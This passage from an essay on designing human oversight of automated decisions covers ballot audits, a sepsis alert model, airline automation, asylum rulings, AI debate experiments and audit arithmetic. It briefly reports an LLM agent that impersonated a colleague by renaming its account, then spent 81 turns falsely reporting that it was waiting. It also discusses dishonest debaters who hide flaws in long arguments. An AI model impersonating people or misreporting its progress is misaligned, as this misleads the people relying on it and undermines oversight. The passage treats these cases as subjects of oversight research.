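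Defenders of human involvement can reply that it has purposes besides accuracy. Faas and colleagues mention two ethical reasons for it: it keeps someone accountable, and it preserves human judgement in decisions that affect people's lives. A rejected loan applicant may want an explanation from someone who can change the decision. Some decisions also depend on values as well as forecasts, as when a bail judge considers who will look after a defendant's child.

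A right to contest decisions can also make human review more accurate. The overseer who caught 70% of errors and overrode 10% of correct outputs made results worse when a system was wrong in only 20 of 1,000 cases. Suppose the 1,000 cases are a lender's refusals, and she reviews only appeals, which come from half of the wrongly refused applicants and 5% of the rightly refused ones. She receives 59 appeals, fixes seven errors and creates about five. She may do better than this, because people who appeal can supply information the system never had. But the ten wrongly refused applicants who don't appeal get no help, and they may be those with the least time or confidence.

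Accountability is a weaker defence of human oversight when the overseer has no real control. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that give people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm. A bail judge who can question the defendant and depart from a recommendation can fairly be held responsible for the result. Holding someone responsible when she has only 15 seconds per case is unfair, and protects her employer more than the public. An organisation can accept both Green's criticism and the reply to it if it uses whatever method the evidence supports to catch errors, and separately gives appeals to people with the time and authority to deal with them.

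### Four kinds of task

Gaube and colleagues distinguish people who correct individual outputs as they appear, people who watch results over a longer period and can have the system changed, and people who enforce legal and contractual duties. An organisation should divide its effort among them according to the task. The table pairs four kinds of task with arrangements that suit them.

| Kind of task | Example | Arrangement | State of the evidence |
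|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable, with prompt feedback | Counting ballots | Automate, and audit random samples | In use on a large scale |
| Noisy outcomes over many similar cases | Warning of sepsis | Supervise overall performance, and limit overrides | Good evidence of the problems, less on the remedies |
| Usually predictable, with rare novel failures | Flying an airliner | Send anomalies to people, and keep them in practice | Some evidence on practice, little on how much is enough |
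| Outcomes late, contested or unobservable | Deciding asylum claims | Leave the decision with people, and compare independent judgements | Mostly inferred |

The studies behind the table each tested one part of an arrangement in one field, so the scheme as a whole is an inference.

### Automate and audit: counting ballots

Scanners count most paper ballots in American elections. Most voters mark the paper clearly, and an official can check any ballot by looking at it, so there would be little point in having someone watch the scanner all day. In 2017 Colorado introduced statewide *risk-limiting audits* instead. Officials draw ballots at random and compare them with the machine's results until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If they don't find it, they count every ballot by hand. A close race needs a larger sample, so most of the effort goes to races where small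 errors could change the result.

Georgia's 2020 presidential race was so close that officials recounted all of the roughly five million ballots by hand. According to the state, the recount changed the total vote by about 0.1% and the margin by about 0.01%. Officials also found about 2,600 ballots missing from one county's first count, which they blamed on staff, not equipment. People also make mistakes when counting by hand, so the scanners may have been more accurate than this comparison suggests.

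Other organisations can use the same approach. If an auditor checks 300 outputs chosen at random and finds no errors, the system's error rate is very probably below 1%, because a system that was wrong 1% of the time would pass this check only about 5% of the time. A sample of 300 is almost as informative about a million outputs as about ten thousand. But a sample that small is no use for very rare disasters. To show with the same confidence that errors occur less than once in 100,000 outputs, the auditor would have to check about 300,000.

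### Watch the totals: warning of sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and many American hospitals have used software from the medical-records company Epic to warn of it. Some patients with alarming signs recover and others deteriorate unexpectedly, so a nurse can learn little about the software from one false alarm. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked its warnings across more than 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. The software missed about two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. It scored 0.63 for distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. This was well below the developer's own figures. Epic has since revised the model, so these results describe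 an older version, but they show that a hospital can learn how well such software works by reviewing many cases together.

The number of cases matters for the same reason when conditions change. Suppose a lender's rule is normally wrong about 20% of its borrowers and a recession raises this to 25%. The lender would need about 420 cases to have a good chance of noticing the change without too many false alarms. A loan officer who learns what happened to 50 borrowers a year would need more than eight years to see that many. A lender that learns the results of 5,000 loans a month would need a few days, although it would still have to wait for borrowers to miss payments.

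Some faults appear only when many decisions are examined together. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined software that chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software gave Black patients lower scores. Correcting the bias would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those selected automatically from about 18% to 47%.

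People on the front line should probably have limited power to override a rule of this kind. Most bail judges made decisions worse when they overrode an algorithm, and managers who more often made exceptions to a hiring test chose workers who left sooner. The recommendation to limit overrides is an inference from these poor results, since those studies didn't randomly assign anyone to stricter limits. An employer could require written reasons and compare the results of each person's overrides. Article 14 requires overseers of high-risk systems to be able to disregard an output "in any particular situation", so an employer probably can't abolish overrides for these systems, though it may be able to require a supervisor's approval.

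Staff whose overrides are limited should still be able to pass on news. A loan officer who hears of a factory closure could tell someone with the power to suspend the rule for the whole town.

### Keep people in practice: flying an airliner

Autopilots do most of the flying on a typical airline journey. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic. Without reliable readings, the autopilot disconnected. The crew then put the aircraft into a stall and it crashed, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the pilots had received no training in flying manually at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings.

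The automation did pass the problem to people, but they had little time to understand it. Gaube and colleagues therefore hold that a handover is safe only if the person taking over is aware of the situation. Sending anomalies to a person helps only if she has enough time, the right information and recent practice.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, even though they seldom flew by hand. They had more trouble with tasks that required thought, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Practice should therefore include diagnosing failures as well as handling the controls. Simulators can provide this practice far more often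 than ordinary work does. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 flights, a pilot who makes 500 flights a year will meet it about once every 20 years. If she practised it in two simulator sessions a year, she would meet it 40 times over the same period.

Hospitals could have doctors perform some colonoscopies without AI to prevent a decline in their performance. Nobody knows how many would be enough, and the patients examined this way might miss the benefit of AI.

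Recognising an anomaly can be harder than deciding who should handle it. A model's stated confidence was a poor guide to which questions people could answer better than it could. An aircraft can compare several sensors, and a similar check may be possible for AI agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

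In 72% of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the record contained evidence contradicting the agents' mistake before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. An independent check for such contradictions could alert a person to step in. But a language model did the annotation, and because the study covered only failed runs, it can't show how often successful runs contain similar contradictions or how many false alarms the person would have to deal with.

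### Leave it with people: deciding asylum claims

An asylum judge has to decide whether someone would face persecution at home. If she refuses the claim, she seldom hears what happened to the person, and if she accepts it, nobody can find out what would have happened if the person had been sent back. Emergency physicians also get limited feedback, though the problem is milder. Robinson and colleagues note that they hear mainly about patients who come back or whom another department is reluctant to admit.

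An algorithm trained on past asylum decisions would learn to copy judgements that may be wrong. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, found that Colombian applicants in Miami had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another in the same building. If the two judges saw similar mixtures of cases, their error rates must average at least 41.5%, half the gap between their grant rates, whatever the right answers were. For example, if 50% of the applicants deserved asylum, the strict judge was wrong in at least 45% of cases and the lenient one in at least 38%.

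In tasks where nobody knows the right answers, disagreement can still prove that judges are making mistakes, but agreement can't prove that they are right. For such tasks, it seems sensible to leave the decision with a person, have a second person independently judge a random sample of cases, and send disagreements to a third. An AI system could still find relevant documents. This recommendation is an inference, because without known outcomes no one can show that the arrangement produces more correct decisions.

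The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a way to assess a single judge without outcomes. An expert should give different answers to different cases and the same answer when a case comes up again. Their index divides how much the judge's ratings vary between cases by how much they vary when the same case is repeated:

index = variance between different cases / variance between repeated ratings of the same case

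Suppose a judge's average ratings of different claims have a standard deviation of 20 points, and her repeated ratings of the same claim have a standard deviation of 5. Her index is 400/25, or 16. A colleague whose figures are 10 and 5 has an index of 4, because her ratings differ less from claim to claim. The method can identify careless judges, but a high index is weak evidence of skill. A judge who rated applicants by their star signs could have an index of 100 or more, and a fixed algorithm would have an infinite index however wrong it was, because it always gives the same claim the same rating. Robinson and colleagues add that the method requires judges to rate the same set of cases, and gives little guidance on which cases count as similar in ordinary work.

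*Reciprocal scoring* is a way to score forecasts that nobody will be able to check. *Reciprocal Scoring: A Method for Forecasting Unanswerable Questions* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes rewarding forecasters for predicting what a separate group of skilled forecasters will say. If each group expects the other to reason well, its members should try to work out the truth. In tests on questions that did have answers, the method encouraged accuracy about as well as ordinary scoring did.

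The method can discourage people from using what only they know. If a forecaster has private evidence that a risk is 60% but expects the other group to say 30%, she scores better by saying 30%. The method would also have rewarded the economists who all missed the same recessions. It suits questions where skilled people have the same evidence and need a reason to think hard about it, but not those where one person may know something decisive.

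### Debate before a human judge

AI developers have a similar problem when a system knows more than the people assessing its answers. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggests having two AI systems argue for different answers before a human judge, with each rewarded for winning.

Suppose two systems disagree about whether a 300-page contract lets a tenant leave early. One says yes and quotes clause 12. The other replies that clause 47 cancels clause 12 for leases under five years. The judge can check clause 47 and the length of the lease without reading the whole contract. The hope is that a false claim will have a weak point that an opponent can find and the judge can verify.

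Most experiments create the difference in knowledge artificially. The debaters can read a long story, but the judge, who must choose between two answers to a question about it, can't. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used people as debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw neither the story nor the arguments.

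Debate is less clearly useful when the judge can see everything the debaters can. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker language models to judge stronger ones on a wider range of tasks. On every task, the judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who argued for a randomly assigned answer. They also did better with debate than on their own when the debaters had a text that the judges couldn't see, but on the other tasks the results of that comparison were mixed.

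Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate between AI systems by asking people to judge factual claims about COVID-19, a subject on which they already had strong opinions. Debate improved their accuracy by about 10% compared with a single AI adviser. The gain was about 15% for people with mainstream beliefs but only 5% for sceptics, who were more likely to start with the wrong answer.

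An adviser who is wrong half the time is also easy to outperform. If a system's answers are right 95% of the time, someone who accepts them all will do better than the judges in any of these experiments. Debate is most useful when the judge has reason to suspect that a system is misleading her. Even then, a dishonest debater may produce an argument so long that neither its opponent nor the judge can find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents a form of debate designed to prevent this, but its mathematical guarantee depends on assumptions that real arguments may not satisfy.

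All these experiments used questions with known answers so that the researchers could score the judges. If debate were used for asylum claims, nobody could tell whether it had worked. It might still help a judge notice evidence she had overlooked, which is a more modest use than letting it decide the case.

### How to create feedback

Organisations can often get real feedback if they are willing to pay for it. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and an overseer overrides 200 of them. An expert panel later reviews those 200 cases, without knowing what she did, and finds that she was right in 120 and wrong in 80. Her overrides have therefore increased the number of correct decisions by 40.

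To estimate how many errors she missed, the panel also has to check a random sample of the 9,800 outputs she accepted. Reviewing only her overrides would leave the same gap as hiring records that include nobody the manager rejected. If the panel checks 300 accepted outputs and finds three errors, she probably missed about 98. Her hit rate is then 120 out of 218, or 55%, and her false-alarm rate is 80 out of 9,782, or 0.8%.

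The estimate is rough because three errors in 300 are consistent with anything from about 20 to 280 missed errors, so her hit rate could be anywhere from 30% to 86%. Her manager can be fairly sure that her overrides help, but would need a larger audit to know whether she catches most of the errors.

Planted errors can measure a hit rate with less work, because the organisation already knows the right answers. Airports test security screeners this way, using software that adds pictures of guns or knives to X-ray images of real bags and then tells the screener that the picture was added. If an overseer finds 35 of 50 planted errors, her hit rate for errors of that kind is probably between 57% and 83%. At one planted error a day, the test takes ten working weeks. Planting errors more often would shorten the test, but the prevalence effect could then inflate her hit rate.

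Researchers have tested planted errors as a way to measure oversight, as in the *EduPanel* study of teaching ratings. There is less evidence that planted errors improve oversight. Practice images with more cancerous cells helped people label medical images, but those people weren't checking a machine's answers. Planted errors also test only for mistakes that somebody has imagined, and overseers may learn to recognise them. The organisation must remove every planted error before anyone acts on it.

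An overseer can also record her own judgement before she sees the machine's. This didn't reliably protect doctors from a failing heart-sound system, so it isn't proven to prevent automation bias. But once the outcomes are known, her employer can use the record to see how accurate she is unaided and whether seeing the machine's answer makes her better or worse. A formula can also combine her judgement with the machine's, as with the radiologists. Recording a judgement takes time, so an employer might ask for it in one case out of 20, chosen at random.

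Overseers should see their own hit and false-alarm rates. We can reasonably expect this to help them learn, but outcome feedback alone did little for people in short experiments, so the benefit needs testing. Managers can also undo any benefit by setting productivity targets, which Gaube and colleagues point out may reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. An overseer whose bonus depends on speed has little reason to check more carefully after seeing a poor hit rate.

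### Jobs that mix tasks and change over time

Most jobs span several rows of the table. In a single shift, an emergency doctor may order a blood test that soon shows whether her suspicion was right, estimate which patients will get worse overnight, treat a poisoning she has never seen before, and send home a patient whose outcome she will never learn. A hospital therefore needs to classify the tasks within her job, as the idea of fractionated expertise suggests. This complicates oversight, because someone has to decide which kind of task each case involves, and the doctor has to remember how far to rely on the machine for each kind. In the framework by Gaube and colleagues, one person can hold several roles, so a radiologist might correct a single report and also tell whoever can change the system about the pattern of errors.

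A task can also change after an organisation automates it. A lender may get less feedback than before, because it sees no outcomes for the applicants its algorithm rejects. A new medical test may instead give doctors a prompt answer they used to wait years for. An organisation that classifies its tasks only once will eventually have the wrong oversight arrangement for some of them.

An organisation can monitor an automated system by tracking how many cases have a known outcome within a useful time, and how many errors random audits find. A system that is normally wrong in 1% of cases will average three errors in an audit of 300. It will produce eight or more only about 1% of the time, so eight would be a good reason to return some decisions to people while somebody looks for the cause. The organisation should set that number in advance, when nobody is under pressure to explain away a bad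 result. Such limits are inferred from the arithmetic of sampling, and the right ones depend on how much harm an error does.
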